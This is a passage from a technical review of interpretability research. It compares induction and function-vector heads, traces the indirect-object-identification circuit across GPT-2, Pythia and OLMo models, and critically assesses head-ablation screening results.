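Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by this score with the top 2% by induction score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was on both lists, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Zero overlap means little in the smallest models, because 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is one head, but in Llama-2-7b each list contains about 20 heads.

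The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads have induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, which is high but below the top 2%.

Training may explain the connection. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from function-vector to induction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more useful function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing induction while their attention spreads out to serve other purposes too. In either case, screening the finished model for induction heads could miss some that the same screen would have caught earlier in training.

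### Removing one group while sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Removing the heads with the highest function-vector scores lowered accuracy the most. Removing those with the highest induction scores lowered it less, but still more than removing random heads did.

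This comparison is hard to interpret because the two groups share more heads as they get larger. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated it, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In Pythia 70M, removing either group had a similar effect.

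The order reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the model's advantage in predicting later tokens. In models of 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Induction heads can therefore contribute more to predicting later tokens even when function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot tasks.

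This comparison favours the function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. It is therefore not a fair test of the two mechanisms, but it is a fair test of the two scores as ways to find important heads, and the induction score did much worse.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads brought few-shot accuracy close to chance on some tasks, but Yin and Steinhardt found almost no specific effect in larger models. Both measured accuracy, so Olsson's different measure can't explain the conflict, but the studies differ in several other ways.

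| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B | 12 others, up to 7B |
| Share of heads removed | 1% and 3% | 1% to 20% |
| Function-vector heads | not identified | spared in the main comparison |
| Tasks | choosing between labels, often arbitrary ones | mostly producing a related word, such as a capital or an antonym |

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, removed some function-vector heads along with the induction heads. This probably explains much of the damage in their own uncorrected tests, which removed up to a fifth of all heads. It fits Crosbie and Shutova's results less well. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 90th to 95th percentile corresponds to ranks of about 51 to 102, and Crosbie and Shutova removed at most the top 31. Those 31 could still include a few function-vector heads, which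 might account for much of the damage, but checking this would require scoring Llama-3-8B's heads for both roles.

The tasks are at least as likely an explanation. A model can give the capital of France from what it learned in training, so it needs the examples only to identify the relation. When it has to label a string "Foo", only the examples show what "Foo" means. Heads that attend to earlier labels should matter more in the second case, and the film-review results fit this prediction. Some of Yin and Steinhardt's 45 tasks, such as choosing the first item in a list, have their answers in the prompt, but an average over all the tasks can hide how these differ from the rest. Running both sets of tasks on the same model, with and without sparing the function-vector heads from ablation, would separate the two explanations.

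### Repetition and serial recall

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) repeated the abstract tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and scored the two kinds of string separately. With ten examples, removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered the share of correct answers by 75 to 77 percentage points on letter strings that had the pattern, and by 53 to 63 points on word pairs that had it. The paper's text gives almost the same figures for removing just three heads, but its table lists them under 3%, which is 31 heads.

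Accuracy on items without the pattern often rose. On the repetition task, it rose by 14.5 points, while accuracy on strings with the pattern fell by 76.7 points. The two kinds of string were equally common, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. At least part of the collapse therefore came from the altered model answering "Bar" more often. Some of its answers were also malformed, and the researchers counted those as wrong.

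Doan and colleagues also removed heads when a model started to repeat itself while writing. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the repetition, but removing random heads also reduced it, and removing more induction heads brought some of it back. The induction score is less useful for predicting which heads matter for repetition than for predicting which matter for the classification tasks.

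Bajaj and colleagues give the clearest example of one group of heads having different effects on two tasks. In their serial recall test, the prompt shows lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and the model has to copy the last list. They measure the probability that the model moves to the next letter in the original order. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lowered this probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90.

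In the other test, the model saw 500 random words and then one of them again. It gave the word that had originally followed a probability of only about 0.00065, both before and after the same 50 heads were removed. The model was hardly using the repetition even with those heads in place, so the ablation had little to disrupt.

The serial recall results are less consistent in other cases. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads lowered the score slightly more than removing 25 induction heads, to 0.46 compared with 0.54. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations above 0.4 for both sets of heads. Bajaj's team chose the random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score but didn't match them by layer, so part of any difference could come from which layers the heads are in.

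### Models trained to do more induction

If the induction score tracks few-shot ability, training a model to do more induction should improve its few-shot performance. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short strings of random tokens, each followed by a copy, into the training text of some models, and used the same amount of computation for all models of the same size.

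In the two smaller sizes, training on copied strings made induction heads appear in earlier layers but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple few-shot tasks such as capitalising words or choosing items from a list. It also had the stronger induction heads, so the copied strings did not strengthen these heads at this size.

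Sabry and Belz then removed the top-scoring heads from each layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, the few-shot score fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the model trained with copied strings, it fell by 14.5%, compared with 2.6%. They conclude that the copied strings created redundant heads that the model relied on less.

A simpler possibility is that the ablations hurt the natural-text model more because they removed more actual induction heads from it. The selection rule picks at least one head from every layer, whatever its score. Of the 30 heads it picks in the natural-text model, 12 had an induction score above zero, but only six did in the other model. This explanation assumes that the ablations used the same selection.

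In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models with different designs on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model with about 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying some of them. The third ran one block of eight layers twice on every input.

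Kapl's team repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again leaving the top heads of the other type intact. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the advantage at later tokens. But when the team removed larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt both kinds of performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The looped model's top induction scores were close to the ordinary model's at the end of training, so comparing the scores would not have revealed this difference.

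### What a high induction score says about a new model

A researcher might take the top 2% of heads by induction score in a new model to find its function-vector heads. If the model resembles the 12 that Yin and Steinhardt studied, between 0% and 15% of the chosen heads will be function-vector heads, based on their overlap figures. The list of function-vector heads is the same length, so the researcher will also find 0% to 15% of them. Picking heads at random would give about 2% for both, so the induction score can help, but not by much.

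A looser screen would find more of these heads but also more false candidates. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 10% by induction score is about 102 heads. Even if all 20 function-vector heads were among them, the confirmation rate would be only about 20%. These figures cover only the function-vector role, and a head without that role may still matter for tasks with arbitrary labels.

A high induction score in a new model is therefore evidence only that the head attends to the induction target on repeated text, and that removing a group of such heads will probably harm literal copying. To show that these heads drive few-shot learning, a researcher would have to remove them on the specific few-shot task, compare the result with that of removing random heads from the same layers, and repeat the test without removing any that are also function-vector heads. A result with "Foo" and "Bar" as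 labels may not hold even for the same task with "Positive" and "Negative".

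## Do the IOI head roles recur in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models?

The IOI circuit is a harder test of head matching than copying is, because most of its heads affect the output through other heads. Researchers have traced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium and across the Pythia family, and in both cases they found most of the roles that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. They also found heads that, unlike the negative name-movers, lower the logit of the wrong name rather than the right one.

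### The circuit in GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads in 24 layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, ran it on 1,000 IOI sentences, and it preferred the right name in every one. They then used path patching to work backwards from the answer in three rounds:

1. They patched each head's direct connection to the logits. This led to the name-movers, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4 and 19.15.
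2. They patched each head's connection to the name-movers' queries. This led to three S-inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13.
3. They patched each head's connection to the S-inhibition heads' values. This led to duplicate-token and induction heads.

The researchers identified these heads by their effects and only then looked at their attention. For the name-movers, they found that the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly its output promoted that name. For the heads from the third round, they ran the TransformerLens head detector on repeated random tokens. The most important of these heads scored highly as duplicate-token or induction heads.

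Merullo and colleagues write that every component of the original circuit is active in the larger model, but the evidence is weaker for two roles. The three rounds stop before the previous-token heads, and a proper test for backup name-movers would require removing the main name-movers.

The clearest difference is head 19.1. Like the negative name-movers in GPT-2 small, it lowers the logit of the token it attends to, but it attends to the second "John" instead of "Mary", so it helps the model predict "Mary". It had the largest effect of any head in the first round. Its queries depend mostly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, not on the S-inhibition heads that steer the name-movers.

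A pattern screen based on GPT-2 small would probably mislabel this head. Screening for negative name-movers by their attention to "Mary" would miss it, while screening for S-inhibition heads would probably pick it up, even though it acts directly on the logits. Head 12.3 also shares features with both types. It influences where the name-movers attend, but its output also lowers the logit of the name it attends to, unlike that of the other two S-inhibition heads.

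### The same heads on a second task

Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did badly on their other task, Colored Objects. The prompt gives one solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

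The same three rounds of path patching found many of the same heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats "pencil", and name-mover heads copy a colour to the output. Between these two stages, three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) replace the S-inhibition heads and carry information about the object in the question to the last position. When the researchers blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

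If the top 2% of heads at each stage are counted, 25 of the 32 heads (78%) belong to both circuits. Of the other seven, the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 appear only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the other circuit. The IOI circuit therefore shares 25 of its 29 heads (86%). The researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap, and the cut-off affects the number. By comparison, the circuit for completing a year with a later year shares 3 of its 18 components with IOI, and the circuit for naming capital cities shares 4 of 16.

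The 78% overlap is between two circuits in the same model, GPT-2 Medium, so measuring it didn't require matching heads across models. The overlap is evidence that a head can keep its role from one task to another, and that name-movers copy more than names. It doesn't show what share of GPT-2 small's heads have counterparts in GPT-2 Medium.

The four IOI heads missing from the second circuit allowed a more direct test of their roles. On Colored Objects, the S-inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and patching them slightly improved the logit difference. Head 19.1 mostly attended to the first token. Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

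| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the answer to choose the wrong colours, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the model could have solved the task unaided. The name-movers' response is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the IOI circuit predicts. The connection from S-inhibition heads to name-movers therefore works on prompts without names. A screen on Colored Objects prompts would not have revealed this connection, because the S-inhibition heads don't single out the wrong answers there.

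In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the researchers ran only the first round of the analysis, comparing the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Roles carried over between tasks better than individual heads did. Of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL, four copied what they attended to on both tasks, and one made what it attended to less likely on both. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same answer. Because this round covers only direct effects on the output, it doesn't show whether either model has S-inhibition heads.

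### How much of the Pythia circuit fits the known roles

Tigges and colleagues repeated the analysis in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 70 IOI sentences. They left out Pythia 70M, which never learns the task. They counted a head as having a role if it scored above 10% on a test for that role and ablating it by path patching reduced the logit difference.

They then calculated how much of each step in the circuit these heads account for. The calculation compares the effect of the heads with a known role to the effect of all heads that feed the same receiver:

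$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{known role}} |e_{h \to R}|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_{h \to R}|}$$

Here $e_{h \to R}$ is the change in the logit difference when only the path from head $h$ to receiver $R$ carries altered information. Suppose, for illustration, that the heads with known roles have effects of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and two unclassified heads have effects of 0.3 and −0.2. The share explained is then 2.3 out of 2.8, or 82%.

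| Receiver | Heads with a known role | How a head qualifies | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Name-mover, copy-suppression | Scores above 10% for copying names or for copy suppression | Above 70% |
| Name-movers | S-inhibition | Altering its position signal lowers the logit difference and moves the name-movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" | Generally above 50% |
| S-inhibition heads | Induction, duplicate-token | Scores above the model's average, then passes a check by eye | Generally above 50% |

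Copy-suppression heads lower a word's logit when the word appeared earlier in the text and the model is already predicting it. The score for this role measures how much of a head's effect on ordinary text comes from this suppression.

Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level through training, and they were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the same general method recurs across the family. But given the last two shares, unclassified heads could supply up to about half the effect at each of those steps. The test in the last row is also much weaker than the 10% rule, because a head with a slightly above-average induction score might not do induction in any useful sense. The researchers' check of attention patterns should have removed some of these heads.

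The formula uses absolute values, so heads that help and heads that hurt both add to the total. A share of 70% therefore means that the known roles account for most of the activity at that step, not that they produce 70% of the model's preference for "Mary".

### What changes within the Pythia family

Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, though the larger models do. It apparently uses only one of the two routes by which GPT-2 small signals the repeated name. Screening the model for duplicate-token heads might still find some, because the detector runs on random tokens and doesn't depend on which heads the IOI circuit uses.

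In Pythia, the heads that lower a name's logit help the model do the task, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 Medium. Tigges and colleagues explain that both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads push down the one that appears more often. They also found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers but not the copy-suppression heads, as in GPT-2 Medium. Of the models studied, only GPT-2 small, where the head roles were first identified, differs on this point.

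| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia 160M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers copy "Mary" | yes | yes | yes |
| S-inhibition heads steer name-movers | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token heads take part | yes | yes | not in 160M |
| Heads that lower a name's logit | lower "Mary" and hurt | lower "John" and help | lower "John" and help |

A head's role can also change during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took on the role, and performance on the task remained stable. The researchers think self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they didn't test it. A list of name-movers from one checkpoint can therefore be out of date at the next, even when the circuit as a whole works the same way.

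Larger Pythia models also tend to use more components for IOI, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as more heads sharing each role. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a single counterpart of head 9.9 in a large model, because a dozen heads may each perform a small part of its function.

### Why these studies measure coverage

In both GPT-2 Medium and Pythia, the researchers started from heads that affect the answer, so their results give evidence about coverage but not about the confirmation rate. The Pythia shares measure coverage by effect, although the tests for name-mover and S-inhibition heads are stricter than an attention screen.

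Merullo and colleagues came closer to measuring the confirmation rate. They plotted the induction and duplicate-token scores of every head in GPT-2 Medium beside its path-patching effects. They used the plots to show that the important heads score highly, but didn't count how many high-scoring heads were unimportant.

High coverage is still useful for screening a new model. If heads with familiar roles produce most of the effect at each step, a good screen for those roles should find heads that account for most of it. The screen will also return an unknown number of false candidates, which the researcher then has to remove by ablation.

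### Comparing heads by the information they carry

A researcher who had worked on the original IOI study tried a different comparison, which asks what information a head's output contains. The method, known as input swap graphs, treats one head at a time:

1. Run the model on one prompt, but give the chosen head the input it would receive on a second prompt.
2. Measure how much the model's whole set of next-token probabilities changes.
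3. Repeat this for every pair among about 100 prompts, and group together the prompts that can replace one another with little change.
4. Check which feature the prompts in each group share, such as the indirect object, the subject or the order of the names.

In GPT-2 small, the groups for name-mover 9.9 matched the indirect object. The groups for S-inhibition head 8.6 matched the order of the names, and smaller groups within them matched the subject's name. Both results agree with what Wang and colleagues found by testing hypotheses one at a time, including their finding that the position signal matters more than the name.

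The researcher then applied the method to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. All three had a set of heads that carry the indirect object, as name-movers do. They also had heads that carry the subject's name, the subject's gender or the order of the names, as S-inhibition heads do. The match was looser than in GPT-2 small, and many components in Pythia and GPT-Neo did not clearly carry any of the eight listed features.

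To test the S-inhibition-like components, the researcher gave them inputs from sentences in which "Mary" and "John" had traded places. If these components steer the name-movers, the model should prefer "John". In GPT-2 small, the logit difference went from 3.8 to −2.9, almost a full reversal. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo it became negative but did not fully reverse, and in Pythia-2.8B it stayed positive. In GPT-2 XL, the name-mover-like heads' attention to "Mary" fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and their attention to "John" rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

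Scrambling the same components had less effect than the swap, so the swap did more than break the mechanism. But the altered components included MLPs, and the experiment didn't isolate the path from the altered components to the name-movers. The experiment therefore supports a similar division of labour in these models but doesn't establish that the connections are the same.

The method also showed that two heads can occupy the same position in a circuit but pass on different information, which path patching alone would not have revealed. In a separately trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture, head 8.3 influences the name-movers, as S-inhibition heads do, but its groups followed mainly the subject's gender and only secondarily the order of the names.

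### The same roles early in training

Pythia models prefer the wrong name for a period before they learn IOI. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured minimum accuracies of 32% in Pythia 160M, 29% in Pythia 410M and 36% in Pythia 1B, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. Nine retrained versions of the 160M model all showed the same dip.

They ablated every head in the fully trained models, picked the one whose removal lowered the logit difference most, and traced it back to the lowest point.

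| Model | Head | Attention to second "John" at lowest point | At end of training | Final logit difference | With the head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | 0.9% | 93% | 3.79 | 1.13 |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | 6.2% | 34% | 3.09 | 1.34 |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | 1.4% | 53% | 3.23 | 1.63 |

Each of these heads was nearly inactive when the model did worst. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads for their large effects, so the last column alone is weak evidence of how special the heads are. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, they copied each head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and final logit differences, in order of model size.

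Head 8.9 also shows how hard it is to label a head from its attention. It puts 93% of its attention on the second "John", so it would easily pass a screen for S-inhibition heads, but its output directly and strongly lowers the logit of "John", as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 Medium. Head 8.9 may also influence the name-movers, but the ablation doesn't separate the two effects.

*Detection Without Suppression*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports the same dip in 15 training runs from two model families. It finds that the S-inhibition heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much as the name-movers, but have no large measurable effect during the dip. The abstract doesn't give the model for this ratio, but it is most likely Pythia 160M, because the abstract's other results closely match Dahiya and Blondin's figures for that model.

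The ratio appears to come from ablating heads. If Pythia has backup name-movers like those in GPT-2 small, the name-movers' measured contribution would be too small and the ratio too large. The ratio therefore doesn't have to mean that copying names is unimportant.

Both papers also replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence in which that name is not a repeat. In Dahiya and Blondin's tests on Pythia 160M, this raised the logit difference by 0.95 during the dip and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects. The state at that position therefore hurts performance during the dip and helps by the end of training, but the harm may not come from the information that "John" is repeated.

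Part of the early harm comes from heads that copy names. Dahiya and Blondin found 21 heads in Pythia 160M that worsened the answer at the lowest point. To check that these heads copy names, they replaced the heads' input at the first "John" with another name. The logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the other name's logit rose by 2.3. Later in training, the same group of heads became helpful.

One of the 21 is head 4.6, which Tigges and colleagues classified as a name-mover from about 4 billion tokens onwards. The lowest point in Pythia 160M comes after 2,000 training steps, or 4.2 billion tokens. If both studies used the same version of the model, head 4.6 was starting to copy names at about the time when replacing its output improved the answer. A copy score would have identified it as a name-mover while it was still helping the model choose "John".

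## What happens when the same tests are run on separately trained model families?

The GPT-2 and Pythia studies began with heads that affect the answer and then looked at where those heads attend. In a June 2026 study, Xu instead picked heads by their attention pattern and then removed them, so the results test whether selecting heads by pattern finds ones that affect the answer.

Each of the three models uses about a billion parameters per token. EleutherAI, a research group, trained Pythia 1B on a text collection called the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which Xu lists under a newer collection called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a token passes through only eight of 64 small MLPs, called experts, so most of the model's 7 billion parameters are not used for any given token.

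Xu gave every model four tasks. For each task, the study removed the five heads that best fit a task-specific attention pattern, all at once, and measured accuracy. On three of the tasks, it repeated the removal with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. It also removed each model's induction heads (three or four) and previous-token heads (eight or nine).

### Results on IOI

All three models gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on at least 99.6% of the 500 IOI prompts. Their accuracy was lower, at 90.4% for Pythia, 87.8% for OLMo and 58.6% for OLMoE, because a prompt counts as correct only if "Mary" has the highest logit of any token. OLMoE gave the highest logit to a word that isn't a name on about 41% of prompts.

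The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each group was removed. The average and standard deviation of the ten random draws are in brackets where Xu reports them.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
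| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |

Ablating previous-token heads did the most damage in Pythia, while the most damaging group to ablate was S-inhibition candidates in OLMo and name-mover candidates in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the method of screening and ablating heads carries over to new models, but that the circuit found with it does not.

Comparing each result with random removal shows how convincing it is. Xu divides the effect of removing the candidate heads by the average effect of removing random heads. The next table shows that ratio alongside the gap between the two effects, measured in standard deviations of the random draws.

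| Candidates | Model | Gap from random average | Gap in standard deviations | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | Pythia | −28.6 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Name-mover | OLMoE | −17.5 | 3.4 | 34 |
| S-inhibition | OLMo | −25.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Name-mover | Pythia | +4.3 | 1.1 | none |
| S-inhibition | OLMoE | +11.6 | 0.9 | none |
| Name-mover | OLMo | −7.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The ratio of 34 for OLMoE's name-movers is especially unreliable. The ten random draws vary so much that their average is uncertain by about 1.6 points. If the true average were −3 instead of −0.5, the ratio would be 6.

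The 17-point loss from removing OLMo's name-mover candidates is within one standard deviation of the average loss from removing random sets of heads, although Xu describes the effect as "real but distributed". If random effects follow a bell curve, about one random set in five would do at least as much damage.

When ablated, three of the six groups chosen by an IOI pattern lowered accuracy clearly more than random heads did. The heads were ablated in groups of five, so the results don't show how many of the 30 candidates matter individually.

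### Changes in the margin

When Xu removed the S-inhibition candidates from OLMoE, accuracy hardly changed, but the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still preferred "Mary" on nearly every prompt, but by a much smaller margin. Xu interprets this to mean that name-movers determine which token gets the higher logit and S-inhibition heads determine the size of the gap.

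The S-inhibition role is to separate the two names, and the logit difference measures that separation. Removing these five heads reduced the logit difference by about three quarters. Heads with the S-inhibition pattern therefore seem to matter in all three models, and the apparent exception comes from the choice of metric. Xu says the logit difference also fell more than in the random control, but doesn't report the figure for the control.

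The same reasoning explains the odd 26-point gain from removing OLMoE's previous-token heads. OLMoE ranked the wrong name above the right one on only about two of the 500 prompts, so in almost all of its errors some other word came first. The gain must have come from those prompts. Removing the heads made the model more likely to answer with a name, but this is weak evidence of how it chooses between the two names.

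Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition candidates as heads that read "John" and write a signal lowering its logit. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads instead redirect the name-movers. A head that lowers the logit of "John" directly is closer to head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium. Both kinds attend to "John", and removing either would hurt accuracy, so the study's results don't show which kind OLMo has, though path patching could.

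### Two groups of heads that depend on each other

Pythia's name-mover candidates appear useless in the table, since ablating them raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu calls them correlates and argues that earlier heads have already computed the answer by the time these heads attend to "Mary".

A further ablation makes this doubtful. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together, ten heads in layers 8 to 13, accuracy fell by 53 points to 37.6%. The logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model now gave "John" a slightly higher logit. Removing the S-inhibition candidates alone had lowered accuracy by 33 points. The name-mover candidates therefore made no useful difference in the intact model, but removing them along with the S-inhibition candidates lowered accuracy by another 20 points. There is no control that removes ten random heads from these layers,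 so some of the extra drop may come simply from removing more heads.

Xu also reports that removing "the entire late-layer set" raised accuracy by 8 points. This is inconsistent with a 53-point loss unless the set excludes the S-inhibition candidates, and the paper doesn't list which heads are in the set.

Removing the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 7 cut Pythia's accuracy by 82 points, to about 8%. This is evidence against the explanation offered for Pythia, that it has two redundant routes to the answer, one through those heads and one through the later heads. If the routes were redundant, the later one should have preserved most of the accuracy. Removing the later heads cut accuracy by 53 points. The two losses add up to more than the model's whole accuracy, as they would if the later heads depended on something the early heads supplied. Wang and colleagues described such a chain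 in GPT-2 small.

One step in that chain is missing, however. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads contribute through induction heads, but removing Pythia's three induction heads lowered performance by only 1 point. Weaker induction heads, below the 50× cut-off, might carry the signal instead. Duplicate-token heads could also identify the repeated name. Path patching found them in the IOI circuits of the larger Pythia models, but Xu did not screen for them on this task.

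### Three more tasks

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. The screen looks for heads that attend from the last token to the "32". In the successor task, the model continues an ordered list, and the screen looks for heads that attend to the current item. In variable binding, the model reads "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in" and must produce "Paris". Here the screen looks for heads that attend to the correct city.

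This table gives the leading group for each task and model according to Xu, with its effect on accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | attends to start year, −69 | attends to start year, −1 | previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | attends to current item, −38 | attends to current item, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
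| Variable binding | attends to right city, +37 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

Pythia's result on greater-than is the clearest success for a pattern screen in the study. Removing the five candidate heads lowered performance by 69 points, while removing any of the ten random sets had no measurable effect. The five heads have little else in common. On random tokens, one is an induction head, three attend mainly to the first token and one fits no category, so a search by the usual labels would not have grouped them together.

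In OLMo, removing the heads found by the same screen changed the answer on only about three of the 500 prompts, but it reduced the gap between valid and invalid numbers from 5.0 to about 3.0 logits. In OLMoE, the gap shrank from 4.8 to about 2.5 logits. As with OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates, the heads matter in all three models, but accuracy shows this clearly in only one.

The successor screen did much worse. Pythia's top candidate, head 3.5, puts 91% of its attention on the previous item and only 7% on the current one. It passed because the score is a ratio and this head attends to almost nothing besides these two items. It is also Pythia's strongest previous-token head, so the successor and previous-token ablations in Pythia removed the same head. Removing the Pythia and OLMo candidates did more damage than removing the average random set, but by only 0.6 and 1.3 standard deviations.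 In OLMoE, removing the candidates caused a 2-point drop, while removing random sets from the same layers caused a 21-point drop on average.

### Heads whose removal helps

The most surprising result was on variable binding, where Pythia's accuracy rose 37 points to 86.4%. Removing one random set of heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

The intact Pythia model gave the right city a higher logit than the wrong one on 73.2% of prompts, while the altered model was right on 86.4%. The alteration must therefore have changed the model's preference between the cities on at least 13% of prompts, which means these heads were helping the wrong city on some prompts. Some of the improvement could also have come from prompts where the intact model preferred a word that wasn't a city.

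The candidates put 30% to 40% of their attention on the right city and 20% to 34% on the wrong one, so they only weakly preferred the right one. Four of the five are also attention sinks. Xu suggests that they add a signal from the first token that competes with the correct answer, and that ablating them removes this signal.

That explanation depends on how the heads were removed. The paper reports replacing each head's output with its average over the batch, which would preserve a constant signal from the first token. The companion paper, in which Xu introduced the method, set the outputs to zero instead, which would remove that signal. If this paper did use averages, the harm must have come from something that varies from prompt to prompt.

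To find the heads that help, Xu excluded all the sinks and took the next best candidates. In Pythia, removing this new group of five lowered accuracy by 16 points. One head, 7.2, belongs to both groups. Removing it alone had raised accuracy by at least 13 points.

Excluding sinks did not work in the other two models. All five of OLMo's original candidates were sinks, and removing the group that replaced them had almost no effect. In OLMoE, removing the replacement group raised accuracy by 3 points. Xu therefore recommends removing every candidate one at a time.

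The paper gives single-head results only for variable binding. Of the 15 candidate heads across the three models, three lowered accuracy by more than 5 points when removed individually, all in OLMo. Six raised it by more than 10 points, and the other six had little effect. The paper doesn't compare these results with removing random heads, but they suggest that ablation confirms few of the heads this screen selects.

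### Five outcomes of a screen

Xu sorts the results into five categories:

| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect for that model and task, at least 3 times the random effect | OLMoE's name-movers on IOI |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and 3 times the random effect, but another group matters more | Pythia's S-inhibition candidates on IOI |
| Correlate | The heads have the pattern, but removing them does little because the answer is already available | Pythia's name-movers on IOI |
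| Interferer | Removing the heads helps, both together and one at a time | Pythia's candidates for variable binding |
| Null | The effect is within about one standard deviation of the random average | OLMoE's S-inhibition candidates on IOI, by accuracy |

The categories are more informative than "circuit found" or "no circuit found". The interferer category is especially useful because a researcher who recorded only the size of an effect would have counted Pythia's variable-binding heads as important for the task. Xu acknowledges that this is the only clear example of an interferer.

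The paper doesn't apply its rules consistently. It lists OLMo's name-movers as a secondary cause with a ratio of 1.8, although the rule requires 3 and they meet the rule for a null result. OLMo's successor heads lead their task with a ratio of 1.4. The paper lists the 26-point gain from removing OLMoE's previous-token heads as null because no single head explained it.

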